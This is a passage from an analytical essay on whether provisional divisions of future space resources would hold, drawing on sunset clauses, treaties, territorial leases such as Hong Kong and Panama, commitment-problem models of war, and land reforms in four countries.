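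An auction also gives territory to whoever bids most, which may not be the value system with the best claim. Weyl and Zhang mention that an administrator could subsidise some bids and tax others when the bidders' uses affect other people. If an inquiry found in A's favour, an authority could use the same method to help A, or give A the money from the auctions. The division would then change gradually, so B would have no single deadline before which to use up resources.

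The auctions would have to be regional, because bids cannot travel faster than light. They would also be hard on inhabitants who did not want to leave their star at any price, who would have to outbid everyone else and pay at every auction.

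## Do sunset and review clauses take effect when they fall due?

A holder has a reason to use up resources before a review only if it expects the review to happen. A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires or allows the parties to reopen talks while the arrangement stays in force. Legislators and diplomats have written many of both, and the results vary widely.

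### Jefferson's 19-year law

The classic case for sunsets is Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of September 1789. Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and take its produce but do not own it. He argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so a generation can bind itself but not its successors. To estimate the length of a generation, he used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

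Jefferson applied the rule to property as well. He thought no one had the right to sell a perpetual privilege, so compensating people who had bought one was a matter of generosity. He would presumably have said that the pension fund that bought the asteroid licence was owed nothing.

He also anticipated the reply that each generation can simply repeal the laws it dislikes. He answered that repeal takes an organised majority, which has to overcome unequal representation, factions and bribery, while a law with an expiry date ends without that effort.

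Madison answered five months later, mostly with practical objections. If a government's authority ended on a fixed date, the country might be left with no government. Most property rights would also lapse unless legislators renewed them in time, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, which would discourage work and favour the shrewd. Madison also thought the living owed something for what the dead had built, and for debts that had paid for lasting benefits, such as repelling an invasion.

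Madison's alternative was tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Silence is weak evidence of consent when objecting is difficult, as Jefferson argued about repeal. It would be weaker still between galaxies, since an objection could take millions of years to arrive.

Jefferson's calculation sets the expiry date at the point when half the adults who made an agreement have died. If digital minds that never aged agreed to a division, half of them might never die, and the calculation would give no expiry date. MacAskill argues for temporary commitments because nobody yet knows enough to decide, and that reason applies to ageless minds too.

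Reviews could come in quick succession if the term were measured in computation, an option in MacAskill's essay for Forethought. Suppose the term is the amount of computing a society would do in 20 years at its present rate, and its computing power doubles every year. The first review would come after 3.9 years, the second less than a year later, and the third about seven months after that.

A review that falls due after a set amount of computation would be easy to manipulate, more so than one scheduled by calendar time. A holder with most of the computers could delay the review by leaving machines idle, or bring it forward by running pointless calculations.

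### Who has to act?

Suppose a hundred holders share a galaxy and any decision needs 67 votes. If sixty want to change the division and forty want to keep it, neither side has enough votes, so the division ends if it requires renewal and stays as it is if it lasts until amended. The default decides the outcome whenever between 34 and 66 holders want to keep the division.

A clause that only requires talks usually leaves the old terms in force if the talks fail, so a party that prefers those terms can keep them by negotiating slowly.

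The effect of a sunset clause also depends on what expires. A holder whose right expires has to ask for it back, but when a limit on the holder expires, the holder is free to do more and the people it protected have to ask for a new one. A single sunset clause covering a whole division could therefore end a holder's title to a star and, on the same day, the rule that stopped the holder from dismantling the star's planets.

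The default differed widely across seven well-known cases:

| Arrangement | What would happen if nobody acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreements, 1964 | The interim terms would continue | New terms took effect in 1973 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | Unclear | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Seabed mining rules in the Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | The rules would continue | Governments removed the review conference in 1994 |
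| Moon Agreement, 1979 | The agreement would continue | The UN considered a review in 1994 and changed nothing |
| New START, in force from 2011 | The limits would end | They ended in 2026 without a replacement |
| Section 702 surveillance powers, 2008 | The powers would end, but existing orders would continue | Congress renewed them several times, then let them lapse in 2026 |
| US tax cuts of 2001 and 2017 | Most people's taxes would rise | Congress made most of the cuts permanent |

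### When the clause only required talks

Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms even though those terms would otherwise have continued. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the interim terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start and ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

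The Intelsat agreement obliged the governing committee to report on alternatives and the US government to call a conference. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened two months later. Members agreed on new terms only in 1971, helped by a compromise that Japan and Australia proposed. The new terms capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, although COMSAT went on managing it until 1979. They also had to protect what members had already invested.

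The other members had good reason to accept poor terms at first, because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position when talks resumed. Forethought notes that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to make such a deal. This is a serious problem for a division of space resources, because a holder whose industry doubles every year might be far stronger by the time of the review.

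The Moon Agreement required the UN General Assembly to put the question of revising the treaty on its agenda ten years after the treaty took effect. The Assembly did so in 1994 and took no further action. Fewer than ten countries had joined by then, none of them a major space power, so a revision would have bound almost no country that could reach the Moon.

The agreement also commits its members to create rules for mining the Moon when mining is about to become feasible, but it assigns nobody to decide when that is. A review that starts when holders have used a set share of a star system would need someone to measure how much they have used, and holders would have reason to dispute the figure.

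The review planned for seabed mining had much stronger powers. The Law of the Sea Convention treats minerals on the deep ocean floor as the common heritage of mankind. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference was to examine whether the convention's mining rules had benefited all countries, especially poorer ones, and had prevented monopolies. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the convention's members could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. Existing mining contracts would have kept their terms.

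The United States objected that other countries could change its obligations without its consent. It also opposed other mining rules, including requirements to share technology, and several other industrial countries stayed out too. By 1994 commercial mining had not started, so the 15-year wait for the review conference had not begun. That year governments agreed to drop the conference and much else that the industrial countries disliked, but the United States still never ratified the convention. Members can still review the system, but only if a council recommends it, and blocs such as the largest mineral importers can stop the council from acting.

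A strong review clause can fail long before the review is due if powerful countries refuse to join a treaty that contains it. The founders of a cosmic division would face the same choice between a review clause that could take galaxies away from their holders and one that the strongest holders would sign.

### Made permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The negotiators compromised on how long it would last. Twenty-five years after it took effect, a majority of members would decide whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The text didn't list ending the treaty as an option, and it didn't specify what would happen if neither choice had majority support.

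The conference met in New York in 1995. Indonesia, Nigeria and several other countries proposed renewing the treaty for successive periods of 25 years, but most members favoured an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted one without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got stronger reviews every five years, a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

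The promises made in 1995 have achieved less than they seemed to offer. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Members without nuclear weapons can still complain at reviews or withdraw, but they can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty run out. The decision to make it permanent may still have been right, since most of these countries also benefit when their neighbours have no bomb. Members did reconsider the treaty in 1995, but their decision gave up the right to do so again on the same terms.

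The 2001 US tax cuts also had an expiry date, but for the less principled reason that it helped the bill pass. It had little to do with learning whether the cuts worked. Senate rules let a simple majority pass a budget bill, but make it hard for such a bill to increase deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten. Republicans therefore wrote the cuts to expire at the end of 2010.

When the Bush tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, Congress extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent. It let the top rate rise again for individuals with incomes above $400,000. The sunset made that increase possible. Republicans controlled the House and would have blocked a separate bill to raise the rate, but if they had blocked every bill, the cuts would have expired and taxes would have risen for nearly everyone.

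Most of the 2017 cuts to individual taxes were due to expire after 2025, but Congress made most of those permanent in July 2025. By then families and businesses had planned around the lower rates for years, and letting them expire would have felt like a tax increase.

If a review can make an arrangement permanent, supporters of permanence need to win only once. Suppose each review of a cosmic division has a one in ten chance of making it permanent. After ten reviews, the chance that it is still provisional is 35%. A higher voting threshold for permanence would help if holders could not lower it first.

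### When the deadline passed

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could not become permanent under its own terms. According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026), it allowed a single five-year extension after its first ten years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in late 2020 the Trump administration offered a shorter extension with conditions that Russia rejected. Joe Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office, two days before the treaty would have expired.

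Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, so the treaty was already weakened when its extension ended on 5 February 2026. A month before it expired, Donald Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (RANE, 2026). Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that by the time the treaty ended, the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally for another year.

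American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or include China, whose arsenal was growing. A review could have considered these objections, but the two sides had no new treaty ready when the old limits stopped being binding. Russia said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, though either country could abandon them without breaking any law.

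Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with a sunset clause and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. After two short extensions in spring 2026, it lapsed on 12 June, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as probably its first meaningful lapse.

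Very little surveillance stopped when Section 702 ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already issued stay in effect until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. Without a new law, agencies would then generally need a court order for each target, and they had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

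Congress is still arguing over the renewal of Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes disputes over whether to put renewal into the annual defence bill and whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages.

Critics had already won some changes through earlier deadlines. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it made the FBI's internal approval rules for such searches legally binding. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the FBI had started tightening its rules before Congress acted.

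A dispute over personnel also contributed to the 2026 lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump picked a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the national intelligence office temporarily. A deadline lets opponents reconsider a power, but they may use it to pursue a different dispute.

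Existing permissions could weaken a sunset clause much more in space. Suppose an authority grants a company a 20-year licence to a star system, and the licence lets the company issue settlement permits that last 10,000 years. If the authority honours the permits, the licence could expire on time and the settlers could still stay for at least another 9,980 years. The company would also have a strong incentive to issue as many permits as possible in the final year. Permits should therefore expire no later than the licence they depend on.

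### What the famous cases leave out

Seven famous cases cannot show how often such clauses work. People remember nuclear treaties and large tax cuts because the stakes were high, and high stakes also bring more lobbying and harder bargaining. Historians rarely write about small programmes that end on schedule. A fair test would list every temporary law passed in a given year, follow each to its end date, and compare them with similar laws that had no end date.

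In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that a sunset can make a law easier to pass but harder to keep, and lets legislators learn from early results before committing. Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), her study of the US tax code. She argues that sunsets hide the long-run cost of tax breaks and give interest groups a reason to keep lobbying. The US tax credit for business research fits her account well. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015.

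The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of more than 200 treaties from the United Nations' collection, so the cases were not chosen for their fame. Her research suggests that governments limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will be shared. MacAskill gives a similar reason for making a division of space provisional. Her research is better evidence of why governments write these clauses than of what they do when the date arrives.

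Since 1977, most Texas state agencies have had sunset dates, usually every 12 years, when they are abolished unless the legislature renews them after a staff review. The state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 more, while most of the others survived, often with changes. So a sunset clause can end an institution when reviews are regular and somebody has the job of preparing them. But a state agency cannot resist abolition by force, as a holder of cosmic resources might.

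### What made reconsideration real

Terms changed most where people who wanted a change had something the other side needed by the deadline. House Republicans needed their opponents' votes to keep taxes low for most people, and supporters of surveillance needed votes from its critics. Intelsat's members had growing bargaining power, and their host was required to call the conference. Setting a date did little for the Moon Agreement because its members had nothing the space powers wanted.

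A provisional allocation could copy the useful features by giving titles and limits opposite defaults. Titles would end unless the revising authority renewed them, so holders would have to argue for renewal. Limits on using up stars and planets would continue until the authority replaced them, because a gap of even a few years could let holders do damage that no later agreement could repair.

Expiry has an advantage over a recall order at long distances because settlers can take the date with them. A title in Andromeda could end on time even if nobody on Earth remembered it. Renewal would be much harder, since an authority on Earth would have to send it at least 2.5 million years before the deadline, relying on news that was already 2.5 million years old. If the message got lost, a title that everyone wanted to keep would lapse, leaving the kind of gap in authority that Madison feared. A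 regional authority could avoid most of that delay.

But ending a title to a star system is harder than ending a limit. New START's limits ended overnight because nobody had to do anything. When a title ends, the holder still has the star, the factories and the weapons, and it has to leave or accept new terms. If it has grown stronger during its term, as some tenants of leased territory have, it may do neither unless its neighbours or its own machines enforce the date.

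## What happens to time-limited territorial leases when power shifts?

Governments have often leased territory to one another for a fixed term. The owner keeps title, and the tenant governs the land or keeps a naval base there until the term ends. Some terms were set at 99 years, long enough for the weaker side to become the stronger one. Since nobody has ever leased out a star system, the way these leases ended is some of the best evidence on whether a holder would hand back a provisional share of cosmic resources.

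### Promises from a growing power

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. He did not think the lack of a world government to stop them was enough to explain it. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms, because nobody could make it keep the promise.

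Suppose value systems A and B share a territory that is worth 1 in every period. If they fought, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning all of it, and the damage would cost each side 0.1 per period from then on. A can therefore expect

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

from a war, so it accepts any share above 0.4. The same goes for B, and half each satisfies both.

A then grows until its chance of winning is 0.8. A war is now worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. A demands at least 0.7, and B would rather give that up than fight. The equal split therefore ends, though nobody has learned anything about which side deserves more.

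If B expects this, it may attack while the odds are still even. That would give B an average of 0.4 per period, whereas once A is strong, B can count on only 0.1. A could try to prevent the attack by giving B the whole territory until A is strong. If that takes one period, B would get 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 over three periods, the same as it would expect from fighting at once. If the territory matters for longer than three periods, no share A can offer today is large enough to prevent an attack. A could promise B more in later periods, but once strong, it would have no reason to keep that promise.

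Slower growth in A's power makes peace much easier. If A's chance of winning rose by one percentage point per period, A could compensate B at each step even if the territory mattered for 61 periods. This fits Robert Powell's argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause preventive wars, first strikes, and fights over things that affect future bargaining power. Star systems would greatly affect future bargaining power, because a side that gives one up also loses the industry it could have built there.

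Power could shift very quickly among holders of cosmic resources. If one country's economy grows 2% a year faster than another's, the ratio of their sizes grows by a factor of 1.5 in 20 years and 7 in 99 years. If one holder's industry doubles every year and another's every two years, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1,000 in 20 years. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems already create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

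*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes a qualification by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If rivals can see a state arming before its weapons are ready, they can deter it by threatening to attack first. War therefore requires some uncertainty about who is arming. Interstellar distances would create a lot of uncertainty, because a rival 1,000 light years away would see weapons factories 1,000 years after they were built.

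### Using one term to win the next

A tenant can use each term to secure a longer one, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". In his essay for Forethought, he adds that the aims of those in power can grow too. A group might at first only ensure it stays in power, and lock in particular laws later. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to hold power permanently.

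Longer terms alone would not make a temporary holder permanent. Whether it keeps control permanently also depends on how much each term reduces its risk of losing control in the next. If the risk is 10% in every round, the holder has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 rounds, although those rounds would take about 10 million years if terms doubled from 10 years. But if the risk also halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the holder has an 81% chance of never losing control.

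### Seven territories

Four of the seven cases below began in 1898, when European powers pressed leases on China within about four months of one another.

| Territory and tenant | Term | Power shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's New Territories (Britain) | 99 years from 1898 | China became far stronger locally | Britain left on time in 1997 |
| Port Arthur and the Kwantung territory (Russia, then Japan) | 25 years from 1898, extended to 99 in 1915 | Japan defeated Russia and outgrew China | Japan refused to leave in 1923 and lost the territory in 1945 |
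| Kiautschou (Germany) | 99 years from 1898 | Japan became the strongest power nearby | Japan captured it in 1914 and returned it to China in 1922 |
| Weihaiwei (Britain) | As long as Russia occupied Port Arthur | Russia lost Port Arthur in 1905 | Britain stayed until 1930 |
| Panama Canal Zone (United States) | Perpetual from 1903, but a 1977 treaty set an end date | The United States remained far stronger | The United States handed over the canal on time in 1999 |
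| Guantanamo Bay (United States) | No end date | The United States remained far stronger | The United States is still there |
| Sevastopol (Russia) | 20 years from 1997, extended in 2010 to 2042 | Russia recovered from its weakness in the 1990s | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 |

**Hong Kong.** Britain held Hong Kong Island and Kowloon permanently under earlier treaties, and the 1898 lease added the New Territories, about nine-tenths of the colony's land. China could have taken the whole colony by force after 1949, but it left it alone for decades, partly because Hong Kong brought in trade and foreign currency.

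The lease's end date began to matter in the 1970s, because investors did not know what would happen to land titles after 1997. When Margaret Thatcher went to Beijing in 1982, she hoped Britain could go on administering Hong Kong. Deng Xiaoping refused, and by her account he told her China could walk in and take it that same day. In 1984 Britain agreed to hand over the whole colony, including the parts it held permanently. Those parts could hardly have managed without the New Territories or water from the mainland.

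In return for the handover, China promised to leave Hong Kong's economic system and way of life unchanged for 50 years. After Britain handed over the territory on the agreed date in 1997, it had no way to enforce that promise. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and the next year the British government declared China to be in ongoing breach of the agreement, which China denies.

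In 1905, after defeating Russia in a war, Japan took over Russia's lease on Port Arthur and Kwantung, which had 18 years left. In 1915, while the European powers were fighting one another, Japan sent China an ultimatum and got the term extended to 99 years. China declared the extension invalid in 1923 and asked for the territory back on the original expiry date, but Japan refused.

The Kwantung Army, which guarded the territory and its railway, then used its position to seize Manchuria in 1931, a region hundreds of times as large. Of the cases in the table, this one most resembles lock-in escape velocity, because Japan used a short lease to get a longer one, then used that to conquer Manchuria. Japan still lost everything there in 1945, because it had made enemies stronger than China. The Soviet Union then obtained a 30-year right to use Port Arthur as a naval base, but left 20 years early.

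**Sevastopol.** When the Soviet Union broke up, the main base of its Black Sea Fleet was in Ukraine. Russia leased it in 1997 for 20 years. Ukraine's president Viktor Yushchenko said the fleet would have to leave in 2017, but in 2010 his successor, Viktor Yanukovych, extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas.

Protests drove Yanukovych from office in February 2014. Within days Russian troops took control of Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula in March and cancelled the lease, 28 years before it was due to end. Fear of losing the base may have been one of several motives. If so, Russia resembles B in the example, because it acted before its position got worse. The lease also made the seizure easier, because it let Russia keep up to 25,000 troops in Crimea, and some of the troops already there took part.

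### The canal after the handover

The United States gave up the Panama Canal although it had the military power to keep it. Riots in the Canal Zone in 1964 had killed more than 20 people, and President Jimmy Carter warned in 1978 that defending the canal against a hostile population could take 100,000 troops. The Senate approved the treaties that year with one vote to spare. American troops invaded Panama in December 1989 and removed its ruler, but the United States still handed over the canal ten years later, on the agreed date.

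The United States, the stronger side, reopened the subject a quarter of a century later. Estrategia & Negocios' *Trump destaca alianza con Panamá y habla de nueva oportunidades económicas* (2026) reports that in 2025 Donald Trump threatened to take the canal back, alleging Chinese influence over it, which Panama's government has always denied. He has also complained that Panama quadrupled the tolls after the handover and then raised them twice more, according to Día a Día's *Trump reitera que EE.UU. no permitirá que China tome el control*.

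Panama has since annulled a Hong Kong company's concession to run the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal, at either end of the canal. Panamá América's *Trump insiste en que eliminó la influencia china sobre el Canal* (2026) describes the resulting dispute between Panama and China. According to Newsroom Panama's *As for Chinese Influence Over the Panama Canal* (2026), Trump said on 4 December 2026 that the United States had eliminated its adversaries' control over the canal. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, went further, saying the United States had regained control of it. Tu Política's *Hegseth y el Canal de Panamá* (2026) points out that the canal's neutrality treaty and recent security agreements do not support his claim.

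Panama still owns and runs the canal, but the 1999 handover has turned out to be less final than it looked at the time. American pressure seems to have affected who operates the ports beside the canal, which is closer to restricting how Panama uses its territory than to taking ownership of it.

### A lease that has not started

Britain separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius in 1965. It then evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia (ABC News, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, 2026). The International Court of Justice and the United Nations urged Britain to give the islands to Mauritius.

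In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed the *Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia* (2025). It recognises Mauritius as sovereign over all the islands and lets Britain run Diego Garcia for 99 years. Britain would pay at least £120 million a year. According to the Library of Congress (2025), it would also put £40 million into a trust fund for the islanders and give Mauritius £45 million a year for development over 25 years.

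The treaty's terms for what happens when the lease expires favour the owner, Mauritius. Britain can stay for another 40 years only if both sides agree on terms at least two years before the lease runs out. Otherwise the agreement ends, though for the next 40 years Mauritius must let Britain match any offer from another tenant. Mauritius may end the lease early only if Britain fails to pay, if Britain attacks or threatens to attack Mauritius, or if anyone attacks Mauritius from the base.

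None of this has taken effect, because the United States withdrew its support. The Trump administration welcomed the treaty in 2025, but in January 2026, during a quarrel with European governments over Greenland, Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Britain also angered him by refusing at first to let American bombers use the base against Iran.

The United States is not a party to the treaty, but it operates the base with Britain under a 1966 agreement. In April 2026 a British minister, Stephen Doughty, told Parliament that the two countries had to update that agreement before Britain could ratify the treaty, and that Trump's change of position had made this impossible (Hansard, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*, 2026). British opponents had argued that ratifying the treaty would breach the 1966 agreement, but Chatham House's *UK ratification of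 the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) disputes this. Regardless of the legal question, Britain would not go ahead without American support, and the bill ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended.

Xinhua's *U.S. considering plan to buy Chagos Islands* (2026) summarises British newspaper reports from June that American officials had drafted a plan to take control of Diego Garcia through a separate deal with Mauritius. In November, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement", according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). He and Mauritius's prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan for further progress by the end of the year. Mauritius Times' *Chagos* (2026) points out that neither government promised to ratify the treaty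 by then. The treaty was still not in force in early December.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Mauritius* (2026) argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers by offering such a long lease. That is fair, but Mauritius had little else to offer, since Britain and the United States already held the island and court rulings had not changed that. A cosmic division could have the same problem if a holder let a powerful ally keep forces in its territory, because the ally could then block a revision that both the holder and the rightful owner had accepted.

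### Text, strength or cost?

Relative strength explains some of these outcomes well. China recovered Hong Kong when it was far stronger locally than Britain, while Japan and Russia ignored the terms of their leases when they could overpower the owner. But strength does not explain why the United States left Panama, or why Britain returned Weihaiwei in 1930 to a China that was still weak and divided.

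The wording of a lease seems to explain less. Britain was supposed to hold Weihaiwei only while Russia occupied Port Arthur, but it stayed for 25 years after Russia lost the port. Britain also gave up Hong Kong Island, which the lease did not cover, and Portugal returned nearby Macau in 1999 although no lease was expiring. The Hong Kong lease did force both governments to start talking well before 1997. In Panama, the agreed date gave both sides more than 20 years to prepare, and breaking a promise that the Senate had approved would have damaged American relations with all of Latin America.

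Panama and Guantanamo make the most useful comparison, because the United States acquired both in 1903 and was always much stronger than either owner. It left Panama, which was harder to hold against local opposition, and kept Guantanamo. The Panama Canal runs through about 80 kilometres of another country, needs thousands of local workers, and is easy to sabotage. Guantanamo is a fenced base on a bay, and when Cuba cut off its water in 1964, the Americans built a desalination plant.

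Tenants also seem to leave more readily when they can keep what they most want. American ships can still use the canal, and the neutrality treaty lets the United States defend the canal's neutrality indefinitely. Britain kept the use of naval facilities at Weihaiwei for ten years after giving up the territory. An authority revising a cosmic division might find it easier to take a star system from a holder that could keep one planet it cared about or a share of the star's energy.

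The burden of staying is too easy to use as an explanation afterwards, though, because anyone can say that a tenant who left must have found it too great. A proper test would estimate that burden before the lease ended and then see who left. Still, none of the tenants in the table clearly gave up a place that it badly wanted and could easily hold just because the lease had expired.

Seven cases are also very few, and historians remember them because they involved wars, great powers or both. The four Chinese leases are not independent, since each power was reacting to what the others had taken. Less famous leases might have ended differently. The Soviet Union leased Porkkala, near Helsinki, for 50 years in 1944 and returned it to Finland in 1956. The United States leased the Corn Islands from Nicaragua for 99 years and gave up the lease in 1971, more than 40 years early. Both tenants were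 far stronger than the owner, which fits the idea that cost matters, but these two cases were also hand-picked, so they do little to make the sample more representative.

### Leases that nobody can enforce

Each of these tenants was within reach of an army. An owner's growing strength would matter much less if territory became much easier to hold than to conquer. In the earlier example, A demanded 0.7 because it had a 0.8 chance of winning. If strong defences cut that chance to 0.1, a war costing 0.1 would gain A nothing on average, and B could keep what it held no matter how large A became.

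That would prevent some of the worst outcomes in the table. B would have no reason to attack early, and a tenant could not easily use its base to conquer the country around it, as Japan did in Manchuria. But it would also have let Britain stay in Hong Kong and Japan keep Kwantung after 1945, so an owner who leased out a star system might in practice be giving it away.

The owner would then have to rely on the tenant finding the territory too much trouble to keep, as the United States did in Panama. But a settlement could be very easy to keep if it makes everything it needs from local material and its inhabitants are designed to be loyal. Its position would be more like that of the US base at Guantanamo, which is still there even though Cuba's government has refused to cash the rent cheques for more than 60 years.

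## How have governments reclaimed entrenched rights?

Most of the tenants in those leases were great powers, and no higher authority could overrule them. Within a country, the government can usually overrule a rights holder. Governments have taken back farmland, radio frequencies and pollution permits from people who had come to count on keeping them. Some of these efforts took about four years, and others have lasted decades. The holders received anything from nothing to more than $10 billion.

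### Land reform in four countries

In a land reform, a government takes farmland from large owners and passes it to tenants or to people whom earlier laws kept off the land.

| Country | Who imposed it | What owners received | Land moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–50 | The Allied occupation | Bonds that soon lost nearly all their value | 1.74 million hectares, about a third of all farmland |
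| Taiwan, 1949–53 | A government newly arrived from the mainland | Crops and company shares, over ten years | About 24% of arable land |
| Zimbabwe, from 2000 | The ruling party and its supporters | Nothing for the land | More than 7 million hectares, nearly a fifth of the country |
| South Africa, since 1994 | An elected government bound by a property clause | Roughly the market price | Around a tenth of white-owned farmland by the late 2010s |

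In December 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, ordered the Japanese government to give farm workers a fairer share of what they produced. Parliament passed the resulting law ten months later, as Williamson (1951) recounts in *Land Reform in Japan*. The government bought all of absentee landlords' rented land. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land, or more in Hokkaido. The tenants then bought the land, and the share of farmland owned by the people farming it rose from 51% to 89%.

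The government based its land prices on 1945 values and paid largely in long-term bonds. By 1950 wholesale prices were more than 50 times their 1945 level, so the bonds were worth very little. The landlords sued, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the price. They kept lobbying and won a further payment from parliament in 1965, but they did not get their land back.

Taiwan's landlords did better. The Nationalist government, which had just lost the mainland to the Communists, began in 1949 by capping rents at 37.5% of the main crop, when many tenants were paying half or more. Two years later it started selling public land, much of it formerly Japanese. These sales showed landlords that the government was serious, according to Taiwan Today, and the price of land fell sharply. Only then, in 1953, did the government force landlords to sell most of their rented land. It paid 2.5 times the annual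 crop, or

2.5 / 0.375 ≈ 6.7 years' rent

at the capped rate. The government had in effect lowered the price before it bought. But it did pay, in rice, sweet potatoes and shares in four state companies, as Taiwan Review (1965) describes, and payment in crops protected landlords from the inflation that had ruined Japan's.

Recent research has weakened both reforms' reputation for raising harvests. *The Fable of Land Reform*, by the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer, finds that productivity grew least in the Japanese prefectures where the government had transferred the largest share of land. Other differences between prefectures could partly explain that pattern, and there is also evidence that farmers who gained secure ownership adopted new technology more readily. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) finds that selling public land raised rice yields, probably because the new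 owners could choose their own crops, but that breaking up private estates did not, perhaps because some of the new farms were too small. Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961, and the public land sales explain at most a sixth of that increase.

Before Zimbabwe's land reform, more than 6,000 white farmers and a few companies still controlled most of the country's best land, Moyo and Chambati write in their *Introduction* to a book about the reform. For years the government bought farms from willing sellers, with British help that ended in the late 1990s. In February 2000 the government lost a referendum on a new constitution. It then amended the existing one to let it take land without paying, according to the Centre for Public Impact, while its supporters occupied farms.

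*Restoration of Land Acquired for Resettlement and the Fast-Track Land Reform Programme* uses data from 1980 to 2019 and finds that farms produced less maize and soya per hectare after Zimbabwe's fast-track land reform than before. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the reform from those of droughts, sanctions and hyperinflation in the same years. Zikhali (2008), in *Fast Track Land Reform and Agricultural Productivity in Zimbabwe*, finds that people who received land were more productive than farmers in the old communal areas because they used more inputs such as fertiliser. Both findings can be true, since the communal areas had always had poorer land and less money.

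Zimbabwe is now paying some of the compensation it had avoided. In 2020 the government agreed to give former owners $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but not for the land itself. It made the first payments under the deal in 2025, mostly in government bonds. Some former owners may also apply to get their title back.

South Africa went much more slowly. Its first democratic government aimed to redistribute 30% of white-owned farmland within five years, but it bought mostly from willing sellers and missed the target by a wide margin. Malcolm Keswell and Michael Carter found in *Poverty and Land Redistribution* (2014) that families who received land through one programme became poorer at first, but were much better off than before within about four years. Many other projects failed when the new farmers had no credit or equipment.

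The South African constitution lets the state expropriate land for reform, but the owner must agree to the compensation or a court must approve it, as the law firm CMS explains. South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* would allow zero compensation in some cases, such as abandoned land or unused land held only in the hope that its price will rise. An owner could avoid the second case by starting to use the land, so this is another rule that rewards early use. The president approved the Act in December 2024 but set no starting date, according to Ngcukaitobi's *Expropriation Act* (2025). Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reports that it was still not in operation more than a year later. The Western Cape High Court scheduled three legal challenges for August 2026, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the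 Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*.

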